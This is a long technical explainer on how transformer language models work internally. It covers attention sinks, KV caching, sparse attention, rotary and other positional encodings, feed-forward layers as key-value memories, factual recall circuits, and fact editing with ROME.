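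Heads in later layers read vectors that earlier layers have already changed. In the first layer, the vector at "cabinet" is the embedding of "cabinet". In the second, it already contains 0.58 in the slot for the subject's number. Suppose a second-layer head at some later position puts a weight of 0.5 on "cabinet" and copies that slot. It adds 0.29 to its own position, and most of that information came from "keys", even though the head copied nothing directly from "keys". After dozens of layers (GPT-3 has 96), the vector at a position can hold information from anywhere earlier in the text. A diagram of attention weights in a deep layer, with lines drawn between words, is therefore easy to misread, because the lines connect positions whose vectors may hold much more than information about the words shown there.

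Heads in earlier layers can also change the queries and keys of later heads, so a later head can find a token by what came before it as well as by what the token is. In the two-layer models that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, these changes to queries and keys mattered much more than passing values along a chain of heads.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that an attention head can read other positions only as they stand at its own layer. If the model computes a result at an earlier position only in layer 20, a layer-10 head at a later position can't use it, and the model may have to compute it again.

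Every layer adds to the residual stream, but a layer can cancel what an earlier layer wrote by adding its negative. Beckmann and Queloz's claim that a block adds information without erasing any is therefore a little too strong. Sun and colleagues traced a clear case of cancellation in several Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks write extremely large numbers at a few positions, and blocks near the end cancel them by writing matching numbers with the opposite sign.

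### Why a prefix can be reused

Under the causal mask, the vectors for the beginning of a text do not depend on what comes after it. Before the first layer, the vector at position i depends only on the token at that position and the position itself. Suppose that, after some layer, the vector at every position depends only on the tokens up to that position. The next attention layer combines the vectors at positions 1 to i, which depend only on tokens 1 to i, and the feed-forward layer uses only the vector at position i. So the same is true after the next layer and, by induction, after every layer.

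In a GPT, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the vector at "bank" is identical in "The bank was muddy" and "The bank was bankrupt". The model can resolve the ambiguity only at "muddy" or later, where attention heads can use information from both words. RoBERTa doesn't have this restriction because it uses the text on both sides of a word.

The mask also makes training efficient. The prediction at each position uses only the tokens up to that point, so a single pass over a text of 1,000 tokens gives 999 predictions to compare with the tokens that followed. Without the mask, the model could copy each next token from the following position instead of predicting it.

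When the model generates text, each new token leaves the earlier vectors unchanged, so the program can store the keys and values it has already computed in a key-value (KV) cache. For a new token, it computes one query, one key and one value per head, adds the key and value to the cache, and compares the query with the cached keys. It can discard old queries because a query is only used to update its own position.

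Services can also keep a cache for later requests that begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions. The program can reuse the cache only up to the first difference between the texts. If the first word changes, every later vector may change too, so the program has to start again.

The cache saves a lot of computation but takes up a lot of memory. For example, if a model has 40 layers with 32 heads each, and each key and value has 128 numbers of two bytes each, one token needs 40 × 32 × 2 × 128 × 2 bytes, or about 655 kilobytes. A text of a million tokens then needs about 655 gigabytes for one user. The number of scores is also a problem, because it grows with the square of the text's length. Each token is compared with all the earlier ones, so a million tokens require about 500 billion scores per head.

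### Attention sinks

The weights in a row add up to 1, so a head can't give every token zero weight. But a head that is useful in one kind of passage may have nothing to add in most others. In trained models, the surplus weight commonly goes to a token that carries little information, usually the first. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 405B, a large open model, went to a special token that marks the beginning of the text. They also examined one head in a smaller model, Gemma 7B. This head reads from the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and from the beginning marker otherwise. The marker's value vector is the shortest of those they plotted and the apostrophe's is the longest, so the head has a large effect after an apostrophe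 and almost none elsewhere.

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) uses the mask to explain why the first token attracts attention. The first token is the only one that every position can read from, and because it can read only from itself, its vector stays the same whatever text follows. According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), its key is short but points in nearly the same direction as the queries, so it still gets a high score.

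Removing sinks from a trained model does serious damage, even though they look like waste. A sliding window saves memory by dropping the oldest keys and values from the cache. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts how Xiao and colleagues, who named sinks, tried this. The model worked until the first few tokens fell out of the window, and then its perplexity rose by orders of magnitude. Keeping the first four tokens in the cache fixed the problem.

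In some cases softmax makes a sink unavoidable. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) considered a task in which a model must output the average of the preceding tokens' vectors when a trigger token appears, and zero at every other position. If a single-layer model put much of its weight on ordinary tokens at a non-trigger position, it could output zero only if W_V turned those tokens' vectors into roughly zero. But then it would have nothing to average when the trigger appeared, so it must put nearly all the weight on the first token instead. For models with several layers, the proof guarantees a sink only in at least one layer and at some position. Replacing softmax with a function whose weights need not add up to 1 removes the need for a sink.

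Experiments on larger models support this explanation. In the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model that Sun and colleagues trained, the sink ratio, a measure of how many heads rely on a sink, was 46.0%. When they gave each head a gate, a number computed from the current vector that can turn the head's output down, the sink ratio fell to 6.4% and the perplexity stayed at 10.1. With gates, the model apparently no longer has to use the first token to turn heads off.

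It is less clear what models gain from turning heads off. Barbero and colleagues think it prevents over-mixing, in which repeated averaging makes the vectors at different positions too similar. When they changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread further through the other positions when they removed the beginning marker. They expected training on longer texts to produce stronger sinks, and found this in their own training runs. Sun and colleagues instead attribute sinks to predictions made with little preceding text. Raising the maximum length from 256 tokens to 4,096 only moved their sink ratio from 42.1% to 46.0%, but the ratio fell to 13.0% when they excluded from the loss every position with fewer than about 1,000 tokens before it. Length alone therefore seems unlikely to be the cause. Over-mixing might still be part of the explanation, since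 a model can both limit how far information spreads and concentrate on nearby text.

### Sharing, compressing and skipping

Most of the savings in recent models come from storing or reading fewer keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several heads keep their own queries but share one set of keys and values. If the 32 heads of the imaginary model above share eight sets, its cache for a million tokens shrinks from 655 to 164 gigabytes. Latent attention, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, stores one short vector per token, and all the heads use it in place of separate keys and values.

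*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a form of attention that also shortens the sequence. It first merges the entries for each small group of neighbouring tokens into one, using a weighted average with learned weights. A small extra network, the indexer, then quickly scores every merged entry against the current query and keeps only the highest-scoring ones. The heads apply ordinary softmax attention to these, using each entry as both key and value. This is sparse attention, in which a position reads only a selection of what came before. Some layers instead merge much larger groups and read all the resulting entries.

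An incomplete merged group would include future tokens, which the mask must hide, so a query can only read completed groups. To compensate, each position also reads the most recent tokens individually through a sliding window. At a million tokens, the whole cache takes up about 2% of the space a common grouped-query design would need.

DeepSeek's next model also shares entries between layers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the long-range part of the cache takes 890 bytes per token, which is 437 times smaller than in the company's first model and adds up to less than a gigabyte for a million tokens. Extending the context from about 4,000 tokens to a million increases the arithmetic for each new token by only a quarter.

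All of this leaves the basic operation unchanged. Each head still compares queries with keys, uses softmax to produce the weights, and adds the result to the residual stream without any information from later tokens. DeepSeek-V4 does change softmax slightly by adding one learned term to the sum it divides by. In the "cabinet" example, a term of e⁴, or 54.6, would raise that sum from 22.03 to 76.6. The three weights would become 0.22, 0.01 and 0.05, which add up to only 0.29, so the head can read very little without needing a token as a sink. The model also widens the residual stream into several parallel streams and mixes them between layers, so the stream is no longer a plain running sum.

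The bigger change is in what a position can read. Ordinary softmax attention gives every earlier token some weight, however small. With sparse attention, an entry that the indexer leaves out contributes nothing in that layer, so an indexer mistake can exclude a relevant passage. Beyond the sliding window, the heads read blends of several neighbouring tokens rather than single tokens, so even in the first layer, long-range attention in these models is not a set of links between individual words.

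DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also relaxes the rule that a head reads other positions at its own depth. It has 40 layers, and the upper 20 take their long-range keys and values from the output of layer 20. Most prompt tokens can therefore skip the upper 20 layers, which nearly halves the computation needed to process the prompt. Reusing a stored prefix also becomes approximate, because the system discards the sliding-window part of the cache to save storage and later rebuilds it from only the last window of tokens. An exact reconstruction would need earlier tokens too. DeepSeek reports that the approximation has a negligible effect on performance.

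## How the model tells word order

The texts "the dog bit the man and" and "the man bit the dog and" contain the same tokens, and both end in "and". A model that can't detect word order would predict the same continuation for both. Most of the attention formula doesn't depend on order, because queries, keys and values depend on the vectors and not on their positions. The model gets information about order from the causal mask and, in most designs, a positional encoding.

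### Attention without a mask

Suppose there is no mask and no positional encoding. Let X be the table of input vectors, with one row per position, and let P be a matrix that reorders the rows, so PX contains the same vectors in a new order. Undoing the reordering restores the original, which in symbols is PᵀP = I. The reordered text has the queries PQ, the keys PK and the values PV. If S stands for the original scores, QKᵀ / √d_k, the new scores are PSPᵀ, the same table with its rows and columns rearranged. Softmax works on each row separately, and moving an entry within a row just moves its weight, so the rearrangement passes straight through:

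A(PX) = softmax(P S Pᵀ) P V = P softmax(S) PᵀP V = P A(X)

This property is called permutation equivariance, which means that reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way and changes nothing else. *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026) gives the same short proof for image models. Adding layers doesn't change this, because the feed-forward layers and the additions to the residual stream treat each position separately. The vector at "and" would be identical in the two texts about the dog and the man, however many layers the model had.

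### What the causal mask adds

The mask breaks this symmetry. In the texts A B C and B A C, C attends to all three tokens, so the first layer gives it the same vector in both. But A attends only to itself in the first text and also to B in the second, so its vector can differ.

In this worked example, the tokens A, B and C have the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each layer has one head, which attends equally to every token it can access and adds the average of their vectors to the residual stream.

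| Vector | Order A B C | Order B A C |
|---|---|---|
| A after layer 1 | (2, 0, 0) | (1.5, 0.5, 0) |
| B after layer 1 | (0.5, 1.5, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |
| C after layer 1 | (0.33, 0.33, 1.33) | (0.33, 0.33, 1.33) |
| C after layer 2 | (1.28, 0.94, 1.78) | (0.94, 1.28, 1.78) |

After the second layer, the token that came first contributes more to the vector at C, because more positions have attended to it. A masked model without positional encoding therefore needs at least two layers to detect the order of the earlier tokens.

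*Transformer Dissection* (2019) pointed out that early discussions of the problem overlooked the mask. In its test on a translation model, removing the positional encoding from the decoder's self-attention lowered the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, only from 34.71 to 34.49. *Breaking Symmetry When Training Transformers* (2024) describes a six-layer GPT that learned to add three-digit numbers, a task in which the order of the digits matters. The model was nearly perfect with or without a positional encoding.

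In principle, the mask can even supply exact positions. If every text begins with a special marker, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives the marker a weight of 1/2 at the second position and 1/i at position i. Later layers could calculate i from that weight. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by Kazemnejad and colleagues that the first attention layer can recover every position, and that later layers can then imitate the usual encodings. But the proof relies on a theorem about what sufficiently large networks can compute, and Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) regard this reliance as a practical limitation in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* The signal also becomes very faint at later positions, with the marker's weight changing by only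 about one millionth between positions 1,000 and 1,001.

*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) points to another cue, the similarity between vectors at nearby positions. When attention is spread evenly, this similarity arises because neighbouring positions average over almost the same tokens.

### Learned position vectors

A more direct method is to add a vector for each position to the token embedding. The original transformer used fixed vectors computed from sine and cosine waves. GPT-2 small, the smallest of OpenAI's 2019 models, instead learned its 1,024 position vectors in training. It has no vectors for later positions, so it can't process texts longer than 1,024 tokens.

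Write e for a token embedding, p for a position vector and W for the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. Leaving aside the rescaling, a first-layer score then has four parts:

(eᵢ + pᵢ) W (eⱼ + pⱼ)ᵀ = eᵢ W eⱼᵀ + eᵢ W pⱼᵀ + pᵢ W eⱼᵀ + pᵢ W pⱼᵀ

The first part compares the contents of the two positions, and the last compares the positions themselves. A head could attend to the previous token using only the last part, by making it large whenever j = i − 1.

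GPT-2 small has many previous-token heads. In 69 of its 144 heads, the previous token gets more attention on average than the token at any other distance. The clearest case is head 11 in layer 4 (counting from zero), where the token at the next most attended distance gets about 1% as much. This head works in a more indirect way.

This head does not look up exact positions. Averaging the position vectors in groups of ten, so that ten neighbouring positions share one vector, leaves its attention almost unchanged. The model can also still repeat "apple orange" or "orange apple" in the right order, with a probability above 99% on the correct first word. But preventing every fifth position from reading the token before it in layers 0 to 3 disrupts the head's pattern, even with the position vectors intact. The head's precise information about which token came just before must therefore come from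 what earlier heads wrote under the mask.

Those earlier heads combine three effects. Their scores rise with position, the mask removes everything after the current token, and they give a low score to any vector that resembles the current one, which rules out the current token. The previous token then has the highest score. Suppose positions 1 to 8 score 1 to 8, and position 8, the current one, loses 5 points for matching itself. Softmax then puts a weight of 0.63 on position 7 and 0.23 on position 6. This method works badly when a word occurs twice in a row, because the previous token then loses points too. Head 11 combines the signals from at least six of these rough heads into a much sharper pattern.

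Later parts of the model use this information. When GPT-2 small has to repeat "ninja turtle pirate" and has just produced "ninja", it assigns "turtle" a 99% probability. If head 11 is redirected so that "pirate" seems to follow "ninja", and the head's output is doubled, the probability of "turtle" falls to 26% and that of "pirate" rises to 65%. Redirecting the head without doubling its output has little effect, perhaps because the rougher heads carry the same information.

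### Rotary encoding

Many later models use rotary positional encoding, or RoPE. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) lists Google's PaLM and Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 among them, and notes that OpenAI never disclosed GPT-4's method.

RoPE rotates the queries and keys just before the head compares them, and adds nothing to the residual stream. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, called channels, and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. At position i, it rotates the arrow by an angle of i × g, where g is that channel's speed in radians per token. (A full turn is 2π, or about 6.28 radians.)

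The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. If the query arrow points at angle α before the rotation and the key arrow at angle β, they point at α + ig and β + jg afterwards. The channel therefore contributes

|q| |k| cos(α − β + (i − j)g)

to the score. The positions i and j appear only in the difference i − j. Moving both tokens 100 places further along turns both arrows by the same extra angle, 100g, so the angle between them stays the same. The full score is the sum over all the channels, so for a given query and key it too depends only on their distance. The matrix version of the argument is one line, because transposing a rotation reverses it:

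(Rⁱq) · (Rʲk) = qᵀ Rʲ⁻ⁱ k

Content still matters, since the lengths and the angles α and β come from the vectors at the two positions. RoPE does not rotate the values, so it affects which positions a head attends to but not the information it copies from them.

The channels turn at different speeds. In a head whose queries have d_k numbers, the standard speed of channel m is

g_m = 10,000^(−2(m−1)/d_k)

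which runs from 1 radian per token down to about 1/10,000. The table shows what the fastest and slowest channels contribute for two arrows of length 1 that start out aligned:

| Distance in tokens | 1 radian per token | 1/10,000 radian per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 3 | −0.99 | 1.00 |
| 10 | −0.84 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.995 |
| 10,000 | −0.95 | 0.54 |

In the fast channel, moving the key by one place cuts the contribution almost in half, and moving it by three reverses the sign. This makes the channel good for picking out an exact distance but useless for finding a matching word at an unknown distance. The slow channel hardly changes over a thousand tokens, so a head can use it to compare the contents of tokens almost regardless of their positions.

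### Fast and slow channels in Gemma 7B

Barbero and colleagues examined how Google's Gemma 7B uses its 128 channels per head. A channel's contribution can't exceed |q| × |k|, the product of the lengths of its query and key arrows. On ten Shakespeare quotations, the slow channels had by far the longest arrows in every layer, while the fast ones mattered mainly in the first and last layers. The value vectors, which RoPE doesn't rotate, didn't show this pattern. Llama 3.1 8B also used the slow channels most.

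Two of the 16 heads in Gemma's first layer stand out for their use of fast channels. One makes each token attend to itself, for unclear reasons (Barbero and colleagues wonder if it is a training "bug"). The other is a previous-token head.

RoPE makes a previous-token head easy to build. If every position has the same query arrow, and every key arrow is that arrow turned forward by one step, each channel contributes an amount proportional to cos((i − j − 1)g). This is largest at a distance of one, whatever the tokens are. The fastest channel alone couldn't clearly pick out the previous token, because its cosine is back up to 0.96 at a distance of seven. But channels with different speeds peak again at different distances, so their sum has one clear peak, and longer arrows make it as sharp as necessary.

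Gemma's head comes close to this design. In a short sample, its scores for the previous token ranged from about 14 to 35, while those for the current token stayed below 6. *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (Jonasson, 2025) found a similar arrangement in Phi-1, a small model from Microsoft. In Phi-1's fastest channel, the heads with the longest arrows tend to have an angle of about 1 radian between query and key, the amount that channel turns in one token. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) also links previous-token heads to fast channels in Pythia and Llama models.

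A first-layer head with no positional encoding can't do this reliably. Suppose a text consists of the beginning marker followed by the same token twice. At the last position, the two copies have identical keys, so they get equal weights, and neither weight can exceed one half. Barbero and colleagues stress that their proof covers only a head working alone. A deeper head may be able to tell the copies apart.

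The evidence that slow channels carry content is less direct. Barbero and colleagues' best example is the Gemma head, described under attention sinks, that switches its attention between an apostrophe and the beginning marker. Fast channels pick out an apostrophe exactly one place back. For ordinary tokens, one slow channel adds about 25 to the marker's score and subtracts about 85 from that of any other ordinary token, before the division by √d_k. The channel turns only about a quarter of a circle over Gemma's maximum of 8,000 tokens, so the marker keeps its advantage throughout. Barbero and colleagues call such attention "semantic", but "content-based" is a safer description because telling a marker from everything else requires very little knowledge of meaning.

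Even a slow channel eventually turns far enough to spoil the match. Barbero and colleagues proved that, in a long enough text, a head with a single rotating channel can't stay fixed on a chosen token wherever that token appears. They think this is why Llama 3's developers replaced the 10,000 in the formula with 500,000. Over that model's 128,000 tokens, the change reduces the slowest channel's rotation from about two full turns to about 4% of a turn.

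### Does RoPE work by weakening distant attention?

Su and colleagues, who invented RoPE, argued that it helps because it makes attention fade as the distance between tokens grows. This sounds reasonable because nearby words usually matter more, and later researchers repeated the argument.

Barbero and colleagues think fading attention is unlikely to be the main reason RoPE is useful. The score does tend to fall with distance when the query and key start out aligned, for instance because all their entries are 1. But RoPE doesn't force attention to fade. For independent random queries and keys, the expected score is zero at every distance, and for any query and any distance r, turning the query by r steps gives a key whose score peaks exactly at r.

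Trained models' queries and keys aren't random, so their scores may still fade with distance, and in some heads they do. Jonasson describes a Phi-1 head that concentrates on the nearest few tokens. A slowly rotating channel keeps its scores low at longer distances. When Jonasson left this channel out of the calculation, some distant tokens regained high scores because the rotations of the other channels had partly realigned. Fading with distance is thus one of many patterns that a head can learn with RoPE. Another encoding, ALiBi, imposes it by subtracting from each score a penalty that grows with distance.

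If slow channels are useful because they hardly turn, a model should do just as well when they don't turn at all. Barbero and colleagues tested this with p-RoPE, which rotates only the fastest fraction p of the channels and leaves the rest fixed. They trained versions of Gemma 2B from scratch for 10,000 steps and measured perplexity, for which lower is better:

| Encoding | Wikipedia | Instruction data |
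|---|---|---|
| None | 4.859 | 6.643 |
| Ordinary RoPE | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| Slowest quarter fixed (p = 0.75) | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| Slowest three quarters fixed (p = 0.25) | 4.530 | 6.511 |
| Fastest quarter fixed | 4.459 | 6.468 |

As predicted, fixing the slowest quarter did no harm. It improved the model only slightly, though, and on Wikipedia, fixing the fastest quarter also gave slightly better results than ordinary RoPE. The experiment is better evidence that slow rotations are unnecessary than that they are harmful, at least at the tested length of 8,192 tokens. Barbero and colleagues expected larger gains on longer texts but lacked the computing power to check.

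Google has since adopted p-RoPE in Gemma 4. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the layers that attend to the whole text use it with p = 0.25, so three quarters of their channels don't rotate. The layers that attend only to nearby tokens use ordinary RoPE. One motive was to save memory, since the change helps shrink part of the key-value cache by 37.5%. Google's adoption of p-RoPE therefore doesn't show how much it improves predictions.

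### Dropping the encoding after training

A model can get word order from the causal mask alone, yet the model with no positional encoding had the worst perplexity in the table. Gelberg and colleagues at Sakana AI think this is because of how such models learn, not a limit on what they can represent.

At the start of training, all the token embeddings are small random vectors, so they lie close together. Without a positional encoding, their keys are also nearly identical, so each head gives about the same weight to every token it can read. Averaging can't make the vectors much more different, so the next layer's inputs are nearly identical too. Gelberg and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, the training signal that would push a head towards a positional pattern is also small in every layer. For a text that repeats a single token, the signal for the query and key weights is exactly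 zero. With RoPE, the attention scores differ by distance even in that text, so a head can start learning at once. Consistent with this, they found that in untrained models the signal towards attending to the previous token was much weaker without RoPE, and the gap grew in deeper layers.

If RoPE mainly helps a model learn, it might be possible to remove it afterwards. Gelberg and colleagues call this method DroPE. They trained a model with about 500 million parameters for 16,000 steps, and varied when they removed RoPE:

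| Steps with RoPE | Steps without RoPE | Final perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0 | 21.72 |
| 14,000 | 2,000 | 21.73 |
| 8,000 | 8,000 | 22.42 |
| 0 | 16,000 | 23.77 |

The DroPE model, trained for 14,000 steps with RoPE and 2,000 without it, almost exactly matched a model that used RoPE throughout. The last 2,000 steps used a higher learning rate than the original training, so such a close match may be partly luck. But a model trained without RoPE from the start was clearly worse, although it had the same final design and the same number of training steps as the DroPE model.

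The final stretch of training is necessary because the weights have adapted to the rotations. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) reports that when DroPE removed the main encoding from a model with 120 billion parameters, the loss rose by about 0.12, which corresponds to a 13% higher perplexity, and then recovered quickly.

DroPE is meant to let models handle texts longer than those they were trained on, where RoPE produces angles that did not occur in training. The usual remedy is to slow the rotations, but this most distorts the slow channels, which heads use to match content. Gelberg and colleagues compared the methods on SmolLM, a 360-million-parameter model, by hiding a number in a text twice as long as the model's training texts. The DroPE version retrieved the number 74.9% of the time, compared with 48.3% for the version using YaRN, a popular way of slowing the rotations. DroPE also did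 better than the rotation-slowing methods on long-text tasks with Llama 2 7B.

These results show that a trained model can do without an explicit position encoding, but they leave open whether it can do without word order. The DroPE model still has its causal mask, so from the second layer on, its vectors can depend on the order of the earlier tokens. It also trained only on text in its normal order, and its perplexity measures how well it predicts such text. Measuring how much a model depends on word order requires changing the order, for example by training on shuffled text.

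### Attention by place and attention by content

The phrase "relations between positions" can refer to two kinds of attention. In positional attention, a head weights tokens by where they are in the sequence. For example, a previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one. In content-based attention, the weights depend on what the vectors contain, and the positions are only where those vectors are located.

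*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) gives a test for whether a head is acting on position or content. The test rearranges the vectors at earlier positions while keeping the current position fixed. The head is acting positionally if each place keeps its score, and on content, which the paper calls "symbolic" behaviour, if each score moves with its vector. A head can do both at once only if all the scores are equal, because when two vectors are swapped, positional behaviour requires the two places to keep their scores and symbolic behaviour requires them to exchange scores. A head with no positional encoding always acts on content by this definition, although the vectors it compares may contain some information about word order from earlier layers.

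Real heads fall in between. Urrutia and colleagues gave a Gemma 2 model a list of 256 people and their favourite colours, then asked for one person's colour. Heads in early layers tended to be more positional, and those in later layers more content-based. Slow channels were associated with content-based behaviour, and moderately fast ones with positional behaviour. The fastest channels appeared nearly uniform, which seems to conflict with the positional heads in Gemma 7B. But the test averages attention over blocks of tokens, which may have hidden the effect of the fastest channel, since it makes a full turn about every six tokens.

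They also trained very small transformers, each with one head and one channel, to test whether rotation speed matters. Slow channels failed to output the symbol at a given place, while fast channels failed to find the entry for a given symbol. Finding the last occurrence of a repeated symbol requires both content and place, so no single channel could do it, but one fixed channel and one rotating channel together could.

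Large models usually have to use the same heads to track position and match content. *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) points out that if a head uses *a* of its *h* query and key numbers for position, only *h* − *a* are left for matching content. It proposes handling position in a separate component.

Whether a head selects a token by position or by content matters for the claim that a language model only relates token positions to one another. In "The keys to the cabinet", a head at "cabinet" might read "keys" because it is three places back, or because its vector marks it as a plural noun. If the phrase becomes "The keys to the old cabinet", a head that always reads three places back now reads "to", while a head that selects plural nouns still reads "keys". Both heads relate one position to another, but only the second selects "keys" because of information about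 the word. Even the first head copies a value computed from the vector it reads, so its output still depends on content.

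## From the final vector to the chosen token

An attention head can bring the information that "keys" is plural to the position of "cabinet", but it can only copy and average that information. The feed-forward layer, which comes next in each block, can combine the information that has arrived at a position. It can also add information that isn't in the text, such as the name of a country's capital. After the last block, the model turns its final vector into a score for every token, and a separate program picks a token.

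### The feed-forward layer

The layer multiplies the vector x at a position by one matrix, applies a simple function f to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix:

FF(x) = f(xKᵀ + b) V

K and V each have one row per hidden unit, and b has one number per unit. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the typical number of units as four times the length of x. A common choice for f is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without f, the two matrices would collapse into one, and the layer could only add up its inputs in fixed proportions. Unit by unit, the formula is

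FF(x) = Σ f(x · kᵢ + bᵢ) vᵢ

Each unit compares x with its own vector kᵢ and adds its own vector vᵢ in proportion to the match.

In the worked example of attention, the vector at "cabinet" ended up as (1, 1, −1, 0, 0.58, 0.05). The third number marks "cabinet" as singular, and the fifth marks the subject as plural. Suppose one unit has k = (0, 0, −1, 0, 2, 0), b = −1 and v = (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0). Its score is 1 + 1.16 − 1 = 1.16, so it adds 1.16 to the fifth slot, which becomes 1.74. For every other combination of subject and nearest noun, the score is negative and the unit adds nothing:

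| Subject | Nearest noun | Score | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| plural | singular | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| plural | plural | −0.84 | 0 |
| singular | singular | −1.16 | 0 |
| singular | plural | −3.16 | 0 |

No weighted sum of the two inputs could produce the last column. The unit raises the score for "are" only when the subject is plural and a rule based on the nearest noun would wrongly choose "is".

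Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, called kᵢ a key and vᵢ a value, and described the layer as a store of memories. These keys and values are weights that stay fixed after training, whereas attention computes its keys and values afresh from each text. Feed-forward layers also hold most of the model's weights. With vectors of length d, a typical feed-forward layer has 8d² weights and an attention layer has 4d².

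"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" examines what the keys respond to, using a sample of 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. Graduate students read the 25 training passages that activated each key most and found at least one pattern for every key. A key in layer 1 responded to passages ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 16 to passages about television shows. Patterns such as a shared last word were more common up to layer 9, and patterns of topic or meaning after that.

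The evidence about the values is weaker. If a value stores a prediction, its highest-scoring token should be the one that followed the passage that most activated its key. In the upper layers, this was true for up to 3.5% of units, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance. Between 10% and 50% of a layer's units were active at once, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any single value. This suggests that a layer's output usually combines hundreds of memories.

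### Recalling a capital city

When a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", the answer comes from its weights, because the prompt doesn't contain it. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) traced how one model does this. Feed-forward layers, especially the first, add information to the vector at "France". At "is", attention heads in later layers attend to "France" and raise the score of "Paris". Several of these heads also move information in unrelated tasks.

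Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, tested such a route on about 1,200 facts in the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers. One of their examples is "Beats Music is owned by", which the model completes with "Apple". They stopped the last position from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") in nine neighbouring layers at a time. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words, which express the relation, cut the probability by 35% to 45% at earlier layers, so the last position receives the relation before the subject.

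The vector at the subject's last token comes to encode attributes of the subject. When Geva and colleagues scored the vocabulary against this vector for "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". Across subjects, close to half of the top 50 tokens were words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Disabling ten early feed-forward layers at that position reduced this share by about 88%, while disabling attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

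Attention then extracts one attribute. In 68.2% of the queries, the answer was the top token in the output of at least one attention layer at the last position. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so the heads don't simply copy that vector's top token. Some heads perform part of the lookup themselves. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes a head that produces some capitals even when its only input is the embedding of a country's name.

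Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, found the layer at which the subject's vector stops affecting the answer in Gemma-3-4B-it, a Google model with 34 layers. They used activation patching, which copies an internal vector from one run of a model into another. In a prompt asking for Russia's capital, they replaced the vector at "Russia" with the one from the same prompt about Japan. Up to layer 21, the replacement changed the answer to "Tokyo". From layer 22 on, the answer stayed "Moscow", because later positions already contained the necessary information from the original vector.

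A question can also require two facts. For "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Zahedi and colleagues found information about Texas in the vector at "Dallas". When they replaced the part of that vector representing Texas with the equivalent for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". Similar swaps worked for 92% of 40 pairs of American states and 98% of pairs of countries. But for many foreign cities, the capital's name appeared at the last position no later than the country's. This suggests that the model had memorised a direct link from city to capital, although it could use the country when the researchers swapped in a different one.

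Some facts, such as who is president, depend on the date. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) found that the date influences the answer through two parallel routes in four open models. The date changes the vector at the subject's last token, and it also reaches the final position directly, where feed-forward layers use it to favor the right answer. The models use both routes for most queries.

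### Locating and editing facts

If feed-forward layers store facts, it should be possible to find a fact and change it. Kevin Meng and colleagues proposed a way to do both in 2022. Their search method, causal tracing, adds noise to the embeddings of the fact's subject until the model no longer predicts the right answer, then restores one internal state at a time. The rise in the right answer's probability measures that state's effect. The largest effects came from feed-forward layers at the subject's last token.

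Their editing method, ROME, changes the second matrix of one such layer, here called W. Let k* be the layer's hidden activations at the subject's last token, and v* an output that would make the model give the new answer. With vectors written as columns, the new matrix is

Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Multiplying Ŵ by k* cancels the denominator and leaves Wk* + (v* − Wk*), which is v*. The matrix C, computed from activations on ordinary text, serves to keep the change small for common inputs. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) describes mainstream editing methods as still modifying W in early feed-forward layers.

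Recent tests support this location in some models but not all. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that early-to-middle feed-forward layers at the subject's last token are also the best place to edit models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Choe, Cho and colleagues compared 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025). In the GPT and Llama models, early feed-forward layers had the largest effects, but in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention layers contributed more. In one of their three tests, though, resetting the early attention layers to their noisy state barely reduced the effect. They attribute this to the test, because switching those layers off completely did reduce recall.

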